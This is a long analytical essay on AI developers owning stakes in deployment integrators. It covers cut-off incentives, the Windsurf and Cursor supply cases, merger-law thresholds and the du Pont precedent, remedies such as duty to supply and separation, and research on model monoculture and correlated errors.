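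A developer with 20% of the integrator would lose 40 from the cut-off in the first row of the table, since it would give up 400 to gain 360. But its co-owners would gain 1,440 and could easily cover that loss. With a 70% stake, the developer would make a net gain of 860. OpenAI's reported guarantee to its investors would strengthen the incentive further, because it can give OpenAI nearly the same incentives as a sole owner. A sole owner gains from a cut-off whenever more than a quarter of the customers would move.

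A developer doesn't need votes at an integrator to shut out that integrator's competitors, because the developer alone decides whom it supplies. Even a minority stake too small to change how the integrator treats its customers can therefore lead the developer to treat those competitors differently.

Charging a rival more can also be profitable when cutting it off would not be. Suppose the developer raises its price to the independent integrator by 1 per customer. Twenty customers leave, and 12 of them go to the part-owned firm. The developer earns 11 on each of the 80 who stay and 10 on each of the 12 who move, for the same total of 1,000 as before. It therefore gains nothing from the increase unless it owns a stake. A 20% stake would earn it 72 from the part-owned firm's extra profit. Outsiders would find this harder to spot than a cut-off, because suppliers raise prices for many reasons.

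### Windsurf and Cursor

Two makers of AI coding tools have each lost access to a developer's models after news that a rival developer was buying the company.

Bloomberg reported in 2025 that OpenAI planned to buy the startup Windsurf for about $3 billion. Within days, Anthropic withdrew almost all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf had less than a week's notice and protested that it had been willing to pay for the capacity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that the reported purchase was the main reason and thought it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI.

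Anthropic restricted Windsurf, one of its customers, because of a planned sale to OpenAI. Windsurf was still independent at the time, as far as anyone publicly knew, as Techzine noted in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). The sale later fell through, and Google and Cognition, another coding company, divided the firm between them, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

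Anthropic also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code, which competed with Windsurf. In the calculation above, Anthropic therefore owned 100% of a rival to the firm it cut off. Kaplan didn't give this competition as a reason, and a wish to keep Claude away from OpenAI would explain the decision just as well.

Kaplan's other reason was a shortage of computing power, which makes a cut-off much cheaper for the developer. A developer that has already sold all its capacity loses nothing when 40 customers leave, because it can sell that capacity to someone else. The threshold in the example then falls from 22% to zero, so even a tiny stake in a competing integrator makes the cut-off profitable. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the developer was favoring the integrator it partly owns or honestly rationing scarce capacity.

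In the more recent case of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, the purchase went ahead. After SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought the company, OpenAI told SpaceX on August 28, 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the last day. OpenAI explains in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It accuses Twitter of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the platform, and says Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

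A developer has a legitimate reason to worry about a customer that also trains models, since the customer could train them on the answers it gets from the developer's model. But the wish to hamper a competitor would also lead the developer to shut that customer out. OpenAI also sells a coding tool, Codex.

Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about 11 weeks. Windsurf got a few days' notice. An independent integrator that depends on one model could ask for notice similar to Cursor's, or for a promise that the developer will keep supplying it if a competitor of the developer buys a small stake in the integrator.

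Both cases also show that when a developer becomes an owner of a business, other developers may stop selling to it. Ode says it uses rivals' models where Claude falls short. Anthropic found it odd to supply OpenAI, and if OpenAI felt the same about supplying Anthropic's venture, Ode would offer fewer models even though none of its owners had asked it to.

### Steering customers to one model

A developer that wants to deny customers to a rival needs the integrator's cooperation, so its influence over the integrator matters. The clearest example is Fractional AI, which broke off its partnership with OpenAI when it joined Anthropic's venture, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic demanded the break, whether OpenAI would have ended the partnership anyway, or how many customers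 the partnership had brought in.

OpenAI can find other integrators. *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* (Haranas, 2026) quotes OpenAI's partner chief, Colleen Kapase, praising AI specialists with 100 to 150 employees, and OpenAI has recruited such firms alongside the big consultancies. But the two ventures have bought four independent specialists since May 2026, so a smaller developer without its own venture will have fewer experienced firms to approach.

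Ode's Claude-first approach, by contrast, leaves some room for rivals, but how much depends on what "Claude-first" means in practice. Suppose Ode has 100 projects. Claude is clearly the best model for 30, a rival's model is clearly the best for 20, and the choice makes little difference for the other 50. An integrator with no preference might split the close cases evenly and use Claude for 55 projects. One that favours Claude only in close cases uses it for 80, so rival developers lose 25 of their 45 projects, although no customer gets a noticeably worse model. If Claude-first means using Claude wherever it can do the job at all, Ode also uses it for some of the 20 projects where a rival's model is clearly better, and those customers get a worse model.

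The Decoder described the top models as very close in quality in 2025. As models get closer in quality, a mild preference for the owner's model can shift more sales, and each customer has less reason to complain.

Rivals may also find it hard to reach the portfolio companies of the ventures' investors. In the joint release on its venture, Anthropic expected to benefit from the investors' network of hundreds of companies. OpenAI's partners have a network of more than 2,000 businesses, equal to about 0.2% of the more than one million that OpenAI says have adopted its products. The partners' businesses are probably larger than average, but a rival developer that lost all of them would still have most of the market to sell to.

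Shutting out rivals would matter more if the rest of private equity joined the ventures. Axios reported that Carlyle, KKR and EQT, all large firms, had not joined either one as of May. If they stay out, they can let each portfolio company buy whichever model suits it. If each joins one or the other, a third developer will have to win over companies whose owners profit from a competitor's model.

### Consultancies that own part of a competitor

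The large consultancies sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and compete with both ventures, and some own part of one. *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI enlisted the four firms in February 2026 to promote Frontier, its platform for AI agents. Less than three months later, McKinsey and Capgemini were investors in the Deployment Company, along with Bain & Company. TechInformed observes that the Deployment Company will do some of the hands-on work that these firms already sell.

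The stakes can't compensate the consultancies for much lost work. If a consultancy owned 1% of the Deployment Company and lost $100 million of yearly profit to it, its share of that profit would be $1 million. The consultancies must expect something else, such as referrals, early knowledge of OpenAI's plans, or a say in who does which part of a project. Bain & Company says that it contributes industry strategy and helps organisations change, while the Deployment Company contributes technology. But Bain also advertises that it can build AI systems, which overlaps with the Deployment Company's work.

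In return, OpenAI gets knowledge from its partners. It expects their customers to give the Deployment Company a broad view of where AI creates value and which approaches work at scale. A consultancy that shares this knowledge is teaching a competitor, but if it refuses, another may share it instead.

So far, neither developer appears to have refused its models to a consultancy to help its own venture, and both are recruiting more consultancies. In August 2026, IBM's consultants gained access to OpenAI's frontier models and to engineers trained by OpenAI, according to *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026). Anthropic has put its venture in the same partner network as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, and promises to keep supporting all its partners with programmes, funding and staff.

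The cut-off calculation suggests that this generosity is in the developers' interest, at least for now. Ode has about 160 engineers. Suppose it has room for 50 more customers, and a large consultancy has 1,000 customers using Claude. If Anthropic cut off the consultancy, at most 5% of those customers could move to Ode. Even a sole owner would begin to gain only if 25% moved. Anthropic would lose most of the rest to other developers.

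That protection will weaken as the ventures grow. The Deployment Company has billions of dollars to spend on hiring and acquisitions, and a firm with 10,000 engineers could take on far more of a rival's customers than one with a few hundred. Small specialists are more exposed than Accenture because a venture could already take on all their customers.

A consultancy is also likely to notice subtler disadvantages before it is refused outright. If the Deployment Company's engineers learn in March what a model due in June will do, they can design a bank's system around it before other integrators have the same information. OpenAI trains outside engineers too, so the size of the head start depends on what it tells them and when. Neither developer has promised to brief independent integrators at the same time as its own venture.

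### Learning from customers' data

Operating data, meaning the records of how a business does its work, could give an owner a more lasting advantage than cutting off rivals' access to its model. An integrator that loses access to one model can replace it with another, but has no way to buy three years of corrections that accountants made to a competitor's draft tax returns.

The advantage would build gradually. Suppose engineers connect a model to a clinic's records and discover that it misreads a common abbreviation. They fix the instructions, reuse the fix at the next clinic, and tell the developer's researchers, who may improve the model itself. The second clinic gets a better system for less work, which helps to win a third. Axios reports that Anthropic wants "templates" from its venture, which are a way to carry such lessons from one customer to the next.

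An integrator's data advantage lasts only if smaller rivals can't win enough customers to gain similar experience. Suppose that every time an integrator doubles the number of systems it has installed, the hours it needs for the next one fall by 20%. An integrator with 160 installations would need only about 41% as many hours as one with 10. If both then completed another 150, the larger firm would need about 81% as many hours as the smaller one, and most of its advantage would be gone. A data advantage is therefore most worrying when something else keeps customers away from rivals, such as a group of private equity owners who send their companies to one integrator.

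Contracts decide how much of the data an owner can use, and the ventures' terms on training models with it are mostly unpublished. Most of Ode's customers reportedly own their software, which is mildly reassuring. LogicGate, for example, planned to put its agent on public sale at the end of November 2026, according to Le Fil IA. A rival integrator could buy that agent or study how it works, but it wouldn't get the failed attempts and corrections that went into making it, and Ode's engineers keep what they learned.

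Developers can also get this knowledge without owning a stake. Any integrator learns from its customers, and a large consultancy has many more of them than Ode does. But a consultancy that installs both Claude and OpenAI's models has reason to tell each developer where its model fails, so its lessons can benefit several developers. A developer that owns most of an integrator can keep the lessons to itself.

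A developer can also learn about its rivals by supplying them. When an independent integrator buys the developer's model, the developer can see how much the integrator uses it and how quickly that use is growing. A sudden jump might mean the integrator has won a large customer, and the developer's own venture could then pursue similar customers. The integrator could ask the developer to promise not to share usage figures with the venture's sales staff, but it would have trouble checking that the developer complied.

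### How easily can customers switch?

The strongest reply to all these worries is that many businesses use several models, so no developer controls a supply that its rivals can't do without. In the cut-off example, 60% of the independent integrator's customers moved to the part-owned firm. If the independent integrator could replace the model within a week, perhaps 90 of its 100 customers would stay. Even if six of the other ten went to the part-owned firm, the developer would lose 94 customers for its model and gain 180 × *s* from the part-owned firm, so it would lose money whatever the size of its stake.

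Windsurf came fairly close to this. According to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, it temporarily discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for its users and soon found other companies to supply the older Claude models. Users could also use their own Anthropic access keys. Cursor was even better prepared, because it already offered Grok 4.5, which was built with its new owner's AI arm (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

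Both firms sold tools that let a programmer pick a model from a menu. Replacing the model in a clinic's billing system takes more work, because somebody has to rewrite the instructions, repeat the accuracy tests and persuade the managers that the new system is at least as reliable. Developers' technical choices affect how much work this takes. In Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, the two Anthropic employees favour shared standards for connecting models to tools, which make models easier to replace. But they also argue that a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, should fit one family of models instead of sending each task to whichever model suits it. They may be right that this produces better results, but it also makes it harder to switch to another developer's models.

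Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also make it harder for an owner to shut out rivals. A developer can't withdraw a model that an integrator already has on its own computers. These models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, but a medical coding system may not need the best model. An integrator could also train an open-weight model further on its customers' corrected bills.

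This helps less when an integrator's customers want the newest abilities, which are the ones a developer can most easily withhold. Windsurf found substitute suppliers for older versions of Claude but couldn't get direct access to Claude 4. OpenAI let Cursor keep using existing models until the cut-off date but refused to supply future ones, including Astra, which it was about to release. An integrator in this position can keep its current systems running, but its competitors can build better ones.

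Competition between developers should help independent integrators, since one that loses Claude is a new customer for OpenAI or Google, but it helps less if those developers own integrators too. Suppose three developers have models good enough for a demanding job, and each owns most of an integrator. If the first refuses to supply an independent integrator, that integrator's customers can stay and use either of the other models. If the second also refuses, customers who want a choice of models have more reason to leave. The third then has much more reason to refuse than the first did, because many of the remaining customers would have to move to an integrator that a developer owns.

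## How merger law treats partial stakes

Merger law lets a competition authority block a deal, undo it or attach conditions to it. An authority could use these powers against a stake that gives a developer a reason to shut out other integrators. Every major authority can review the purchase of a whole company, but the power to review the purchase of a fifth of one varies by country.

### Four thresholds for a review

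The American test is the broadest. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company from acquiring "the whole or any part of the stock" of another if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition, according to the U.S. Code's *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another* (2024). The section sets no minimum stake and doesn't require the buyer to gain control. It also applies however the buyer pays, so a stake acquired in return for engineers' time counts the same as one bought with cash.

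Two exceptions could help an AI developer. One protects investors who buy shares "solely for investment" and don't use them to lessen competition. The other lets a company form subsidiaries to carry on its own business or natural extensions of it, as long as this doesn't substantially lessen competition.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives the buyer at least "material influence" over how another company behaves in the market. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes three levels of control. A company with material influence can sway another's commercial policy, one with de facto control can determine it, and one with a controlling interest has outright voting control. If a buyer moves up a level, the CMA can review the change as a new deal. Influence can come from votes, board seats, or a supply contract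 the other company depends on. The CMA has long presumed material influence above 25% of the votes, and it may examine stakes as small as 15%.

EU merger rules cover a deal only if it gives one firm control over another (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). Control means the ability to exercise "decisive influence", which in practice is usually the power to decide or veto the other company's budget, business plan or choice of senior managers.

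EU and UK authorities reached different results on Ryanair's stake of nearly 30% in Aer Lingus, a rival airline. The European Commission blocked a full takeover in 2007 but couldn't make Ryanair sell the shares it already had, because they didn't give it control. In 2013 the CMA's predecessor found that the same shares gave Ryanair material influence, and ordered it to sell down to 5%.

Germany's threshold is also lower than the EU's. Its competition authority can review any purchase that brings the buyer's holding to 25% of a company's shares or votes, whatever rights come with them. It can review a smaller stake if the buyer gains "competitively significant influence", for example through a board seat.

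Passing one of these thresholds only allows an authority to look at the deal. Most countries also require the companies involved to be above a minimum size, and the authority must then show that the deal is likely to harm competition.

### A paint supplier's stake in General Motors

The best-known ruling on a supplier's stake in its customer is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1957). In 1917 du Pont, an explosives maker, wanted new markets for its chemicals and had about $50 million left in its expansion fund. Its treasurer, John Raskob, recommended buying shares in General Motors (GM). He expected a good profit and told du Pont's finance committee that the stake would "undoubtedly secure for us the entire" GM business in paint, varnish, celluloid and artificial leather. By 1919 du Pont had spent $49 million and owned 23% of GM.

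J. A. Haskell, du Pont's former sales manager, became a vice-president of GM and tracked which divisions used du Pont's products and which used its competitors'. The president of GM's main paint supplier expected to lose the account and asked GM to buy his company. Du Pont bought the company instead and later dissolved it. By 1921, seven of GM's eight divisions got all their celluloid from du Pont, and four got all their paint and varnish from it. The car-body maker Fisher Body resisted until the 1940s, although GM had owned all of it since 1926.

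The US government sued in 1949, when du Pont was supplying about two-thirds of GM's paints and other finishes. The trial judge dismissed the case. He found that du Pont didn't control GM, and that it was unlikely to restrain GM's freedom to buy elsewhere because it hadn't done so in 30 years. The Supreme Court reversed his decision by four votes to two, with three justices taking no part.

The Court decided that section 7 covers a supplier's stake in a customer, although the government had never used it that way. The government didn't have to prove control or bad intent. The Court accepted that executives at both companies had acted honourably and paid attention to price and quality, but it concluded that du Pont "purposely employed its stock to pry open the General Motors market". The exception for passive investors didn't apply because of Raskob's report. The government could also sue decades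 after the purchase, because it may do so whenever a stake threatens competition.

The definition of the market was crucial. Du Pont's sales of finishes to GM made up 3.5% of all finishes sold to industry, but the Court counted only finishes for cars, and GM made nearly half of all American cars.

### How a developer's stake compares

Anthropic's reported share of Ode is close in size to du Pont's share of GM.

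| | Du Pont and GM | Anthropic and Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 23% | About 20%, if shares match reported investments |
| Other owners | More than 436,000 in 1947, mostly with few shares | A small group of large financial firms |
| Supplier's people at the customer | A former sales manager as vice-president | Engineers who work alongside Ode's |
| Preference for the owner's product | Recorded in internal reports and letters | Announced publicly as "Claude-first" |
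| Customer's position in its market | Nearly half of American car sales | One integrator among many |

Du Pont's 23% stake in GM gave it more power than Anthropic's stake in Ode is likely to give Anthropic, because GM's other shareholders were too scattered to outvote Du Pont easily. Ode's other owners are few enough to outvote Anthropic together.

In 1926 a GM vice-president who had come from du Pont wrote to the head of one division that du Pont should get most of the business wherever quality, service and price were equal. He added that the division shouldn't buy everything from one supplier. The Court quoted the letter as a good summary of du Pont's policy, so even a mild preference for a developer's models could count against the developer. Ode's policy would be much the same as the one in the letter if it favoured Claude only when the choice of model made little difference.

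The developers' best defence is the size of the market, because the government has to show that a stake could close off a substantial share of it to competitors. In 1947 GM sold 38.5% of American vehicles and bought 68% of its finishes from du Pont, so du Pont supplied about 26% of the market through GM alone. Suppose that Ode handles 5% of the work that businesses give to integrators, and that its preference for Claude raises Claude's share of its projects from 55% to 80%, as in the earlier example. Claude then gets 4% of the market through Ode, and the preference accounts for only 1.25 percentage points of that.

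A court probably wouldn't call that substantial. It might if it defined the market as narrowly as the 1957 Court did, for example as AI systems for mid-sized companies owned by private equity firms. The Supreme Court has never overruled *du Pont*, but judges have become harder to convince that vertical deals do harm. In 2018, the US government failed to stop AT&T, a television distributor, from buying Time Warner, which owned channels that AT&T's rivals needed.

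### Decisions on upstream stakes

Almost all the published decisions on AI partnerships concern upstream stakes, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) counts eight transactions that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities concluded that nearly all of them fell outside merger law.

The CMA's investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI took 15 months. It began in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. The CMA feared that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI and could restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, which would help Microsoft's cloud and office software.

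The CMA concluded from internal documents that Microsoft had been influential in Altman's return but hadn't driven it. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before the public did, and OpenAI's own staff had organised the petition to bring him back. OpenAI had also found other investors and made a deal with Apple. In January 2025, during the investigation, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing power. The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI, but not de facto control.

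Microsoft had held that influence over OpenAI since 2019, but CMA staff hadn't thought the original investment worth investigating because OpenAI wasn't yet selling anything in Britain. The CMA normally has only four months after a deal becomes public to start an in-depth review, so in 2025 it could act only if Microsoft had since gained a higher level of control. It stressed that it hadn't decided whether the partnership harmed competition.

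Germany's Federal Cartel Office had reached a similar result in 2023. It thought Microsoft had gained significant influence in 2019, when OpenAI did too little business in Germany for the law to apply.

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that the companies' British business was too small for the CMA to review the partnership as a merger. Anthropic's British sales were below the £70 million minimum, and the two companies didn't together supply 25% of any product or service in the country. Anthropic's sales have since risen, and the minimum is now £100 million. Amazon had invested $4 billion through notes that could convert into non-voting shares, and it had a right to advise Anthropic's managers on important business issues. The CMA considered that such rights could contribute to material influence, but it didn't decide whether they did.

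| Deal | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission | No formal investigation, because the deal fell short of a takeover (reported) |
| Microsoft and Mistral | CMA | Outside merger law, because Mistral didn't depend on Microsoft |
| Microsoft and Inflection | CMA | Within merger law, but harmless because Inflection did little business in Britain |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | CMA | Outside merger law |

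The first outcome comes from unnamed sources in Fortune (2024), the next two from Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, and the last from the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). Microsoft hired Inflection's core team and licensed its technology without buying the company, but the CMA treated this as acquiring a business. An authority might therefore look past the legal form of a deal in which a developer provides engineers instead of cash.

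In the United States, the FTC staff report of January 2025 cautioned that partnerships could limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for a developer to change suppliers, and give investors sensitive information that their rivals lack. The staff didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law.

All three concerns also arise downstream, where the developer is the investor and its model is the scarce supply. However, a test based on influence fits downstream stakes badly. Microsoft would need enough power over OpenAI to restrict access to OpenAI's models, but a developer can cut off an integrator's competitors without any power over the integrator. The EU test normally wouldn't cover a non-voting stake, while the American test would, because it depends on the effect on competition.

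### Reviews of downstream stakes

At least one downstream venture has gone through a merger review. OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank formed SB OAI Japan to help Japanese companies adopt AI, according to MergerLinks' *SoftBank and OpenAI formed the SB OAI Japan joint venture* (2025). The European Commission received notice of the deal on April 7, 2026 and approved it on May 4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU Commission approved creation of OpenAI OpCo and SoftBank Group Corp. joint* (2026).

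EU rules covered the venture because OpenAI and a SoftBank subsidiary were acquiring joint control, as Digital Policy Alert's *EU Commission opened third-party observations period* (2026) describes. The venture was also "full-function", meaning it could operate as a lasting, independent business. The Commission could review a company that works in Japan because the EU's size tests count the owners' sales. The Commission approved the venture in less than four weeks, which suggests it saw no serious problem, but this is weak evidence of how it would treat a similar venture with European customers.

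No authority appears to have published a merger review of the OpenAI Deployment Company. A review may still have taken place, since the American agencies keep merger filings confidential and usually don't explain why they let a deal through.

OpenAI made its purchase of Tomoro conditional on any required regulatory approvals. The law firm Slaughter and May, which describes the purchase as completed, advised OpenAI on British competition law and foreign investment rules. That advice shows OpenAI took the British rules seriously, but it doesn't show that the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, investigated the purchase.

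### Three kinds of stake

Suppose a developer holds one of three stakes: 10% of a group of accounting firms, received in exchange for engineers' time; 20% of a joint venture; or 70% of an integrator. The table shows whether each authority could examine each stake if the companies were large enough.

| Authority | 10% paid for with staff | 20% of a joint venture | 70% of an integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
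| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Only if the firms depend on the developer | Probably | Yes |
| EU | No, unless it has vetoes | Only with a veto over strategy | Yes |
| Germany | Only with significant influence | Only with significant influence | Yes |

The first stake resembles OpenAI's in Thrive Holdings, whose size is undisclosed. A developer would struggle to convince an American court that its investment was passive if its engineers were choosing how the accountants used its model. In Britain, a 10% stake would normally be too small for merger review. But the CMA also considers supply contracts that create dependence, and an accounting firm that had rebuilt its work around one developer's model might depend on that developer more than the size of the stake would indicate.

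Whether the developer has control of the joint venture under EU rules depends on terms that partners rarely publish. If three owners had 20% each and formed different alliances from one vote to the next, none of them would have decisive influence. But a veto over the yearly budget would give the developer joint control. A contract clause that let Anthropic insist on safety measures at Ode could therefore also bring the venture under EU merger law if it extended to the budget or business plan.

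OpenAI controls the Deployment Company under every test, but it founded the company rather than buying it. Authorities would probably be more interested in the firms the company buys, which may be too small to review. The EU's main size test requires at least two companies in a deal to each have EU sales above €250 million. Tomoro, with about 150 deployment staff, would need sales of roughly €1.7 million per person to reach that threshold. A developer could build a large integrator through acquisitions that each fall below it.

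Britain has partly closed this gap. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to review a deal if one company has UK sales above £350 million and supplies at least a third of some product there. The other company can be small and needn't be a competitor. OpenAI might meet this test through ChatGPT.

A bigger deal may be coming between SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, and Tesla, which offers xAI's Grok in its cars. Gold (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*, quotes a former US Justice Department official who thinks the merger faces real antitrust risks.

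Britain and the EU are also revising their merger rules. CMS's *Wide-ranging changes proposed to the UK mergers and markets regimes* reports that the British government opened a consultation on merger reform on January 20, 2026. The government proposed a closed list of factors that the CMA could use to find material influence, though Davis Polk notes that the factors would stay the same. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the European Commission has drafted its first new merger guidelines in two decades. Guidelines can change how the Commission judges harm, but not the requirement of control, which is in the EU's merger regulation.

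Vaithyanathan wants authorities to be able to act on accumulated dependence before it becomes hard to reverse, but acknowledges that a test broad enough to allow this would also cover ordinary investment. A developer's venture fund might hold 2% of each of 50 startups, and reviewing every purchase would cost far more than it was worth. A rule could instead cover only stakes that come with embedded engineers, exclusive supply or access to competitors' information.

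### Remedies that leave the stake in place

An authority that found a stake harmful could order the developer to supply rival integrators on the same terms as the one it partly owns. To be useful, the order would have to cover release dates, technical briefings and advance notice of any cut-off in access, as well as price.

In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp's business service for rival AI assistants, Vaithyanathan reports. Meta trains its own models and owns WhatsApp, so it is both a developer and a deployer. The Commission used the law against abuse of a dominant position. That law applies only to dominant companies, regardless of how they came to own a business. OpenAI and Anthropic could both argue that they are not dominant because they have several strong competitors.

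A developer can charge every integrator the same price and still favor the one it partly owns. Suppose a developer that owns 70% of an integrator raises its price to all integrators by $100 per customer. Each integrator loses $100 per customer, but $70 of the part-owned integrator's loss falls on the developer, which also receives the $100. The developer can afford to let its own integrator absorb the increase and keep its prices low, while an independent integrator must charge more or earn less. An authority would therefore also have to check the part-owned integrator's prices to customers.

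Information barriers are rules that stop one part of a company from sharing what it learns with another. The FTC combined them with a duty to supply in 2018, when the defence company Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, a maker of rocket motors. Northrop had to continue selling the motors to rival missile makers on equal terms, and to keep those rivals' secrets from its own missile business.

A developer could set up a barrier between its own venture's sales team and the staff who supply independent integrators with little harm to its business. Separating the venture from the developer's researchers would do much more harm, because both OpenAI and Anthropic advertise that connection as the reason to hire their ventures.

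Limits on shared directors are another possibility. Section 8 of the Clayton Act already forbids the same person to serve on the boards of two competing companies, with exceptions for small overlaps. It doesn't cover a supplier and its customer unless they also compete, but a developer that sends its own engineers to businesses may compete with an integrator in which it has a minority stake. A broader ban that covered suppliers and customers would have applied to Pierre du Pont, who at one point chaired the boards of both GM and DuPont. Such a ban would not affect the developer's share of the integrator's profits.

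According to the syllabus of *United States v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered du Pont to sell all its GM shares within ten years because it considered the trial judge's milder remedy inadequate. The judge had let du Pont keep the shares, but transferred most of the votes to du Pont's own shareholders and banned preferential trade between the two firms. The Court called a full sale the "surer, cleaner remedy". It also held that once the government has proved a violation, courts should resolve any doubts about the remedy in the government's favour.

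### Separating models from services

Structural separation goes further than a forced sale. It bans a class of companies from owning businesses that depend on them, so authorities don't have to prove harm in each case.

The classic precedent is American railways, some of which owned coal mines and could ruin a rival mine by charging it more for transport or sending it too few wagons. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying across state lines any goods they had produced or owned, except timber. Three years later the Supreme Court weakened the rule by deciding that a railway could carry coal from a separate company in which it only held shares. A similar rule for AI would have to state that holding shares counts as ownership, or developers could keep their stakes in integrators.

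Lina Khan, a legal scholar who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, made the modern case for separation in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). The paper discusses dominant technology platforms such as Amazon, which sells products that compete with those of the merchants who depend on its marketplace. Khan argued that fair-treatment rules can't remove this conflict of interest, because authorities struggle to detect subtle discrimination. She argued that banning platforms from competing with the businesses that depend on them removes the motive to discriminate and is easier to enforce. When the FTC published its staff's study of AI partnerships, Khan warned in an FTC press release that such partnerships could "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

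The argument about detection is convincing for AI. An authority can compare two price lists but would have trouble proving that a developer had briefed its own integrator first. The comparison with railways is weaker, because a mine often had only one railway nearby, whereas an integrator can usually choose among several good models.

Many economists object that separation gives up the efficiencies of common ownership. In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007), Lafontaine and Slade reviewed evidence from many industries and concluded that vertical integration usually benefits consumers as well as firms. In *Evaluating the Evidence on Vertical Mergers* (2021), Beck and Scott Morton found the results more mixed and saw no basis for presuming that such mergers are good.

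Separation would cost more if the developer's stake were larger. In the earlier double mark-up example, forcing the developer to sell would raise the price to customers by about 3% if it owned 20% of the integrator, and by 16% if it owned 70%. This objection to separation is strong for a company like the Deployment Company and weak for one like Ode, though a better-designed supply contract could recover the saving in either case.

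Deciding what the rule should cover would also be difficult. A developer could avoid a rule that covered only separate companies by hiring the same engineers itself and sending them to customers. But if the rule covered all installation work, a clinic couldn't hire the people who know the model best, even to fix a dangerous fault.

A duty to supply, combined with an information barrier, seems more proportionate than separation while integrators can still switch between several good models. That would change if one developer's model became as hard to replace as the only railway near a mine. American authorities could wait to see whether this happens, because *du Pont* lets them challenge a stake decades after the purchase, but the CMA has about four months to act.

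## Whether ownership concentrates control over how AI behaves

A competition authority that reviews a developer's stake looks for harm to competition, such as higher prices or rivals that can't get access to a model. It could find no such harm in a stake that still leaves a few people deciding how AI behaves in thousands of workplaces.

People debating whether ownership concentrates control over AI often confuse three things. Market concentration means that a few firms make most of the sales. In a monoculture, many businesses rely on the same model and so share its faults. Concentrated control over deployment means that a few people choose the tasks, permissions and human checks for AI in many workplaces.

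Market concentration, a shared model and a shared decision-maker can each occur without the other two. Suppose three companies sell nearly all the medical coding software, but they train a separate model for each network of clinics and let each network set its own checks. The market is concentrated, but the networks don't share a model or a decision-maker.

Suppose 500 networks download the same free open-weight model, run it on their own computers, and set their own rules. A fault in the model would still affect all 500.

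Finally, suppose a private equity firm owns 30 of those networks, which use models from six developers. The firm orders all 30 to send bills without review whenever the system rates the code as 90% reliable. It has a small share of the market and its networks use different models, but it alone has decided how much checking they all do.

### When everyone uses the same model

Much of the research on monocultures builds on *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms may rationally choose the algorithm even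 though both would do better if both used their own recruiters.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth $120,000, $60,000 and nothing to an employer. Each firm's recruiters rank them correctly half the time and at random otherwise. The algorithm ranks them correctly 53% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
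|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | $76,250 | $75,725 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $77,675 | $75,900 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both use it, and each ends up $350 worse off than if both had kept their recruiters. Because the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking, the firm that hires second gets the runner-up on that list. Its own recruiters would give a second opinion and might catch a strong candidate the first firm had missed.

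The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and it disappears when the algorithm is right more than about 54% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large such losses can get in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

If an integrator steers its customers to its owner's model, those customers lose whatever protection a mix of models would have given them. How much they lose depends on whether models from different developers fail in different ways.

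*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, focusing on the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The models did so 60% of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer to 42% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

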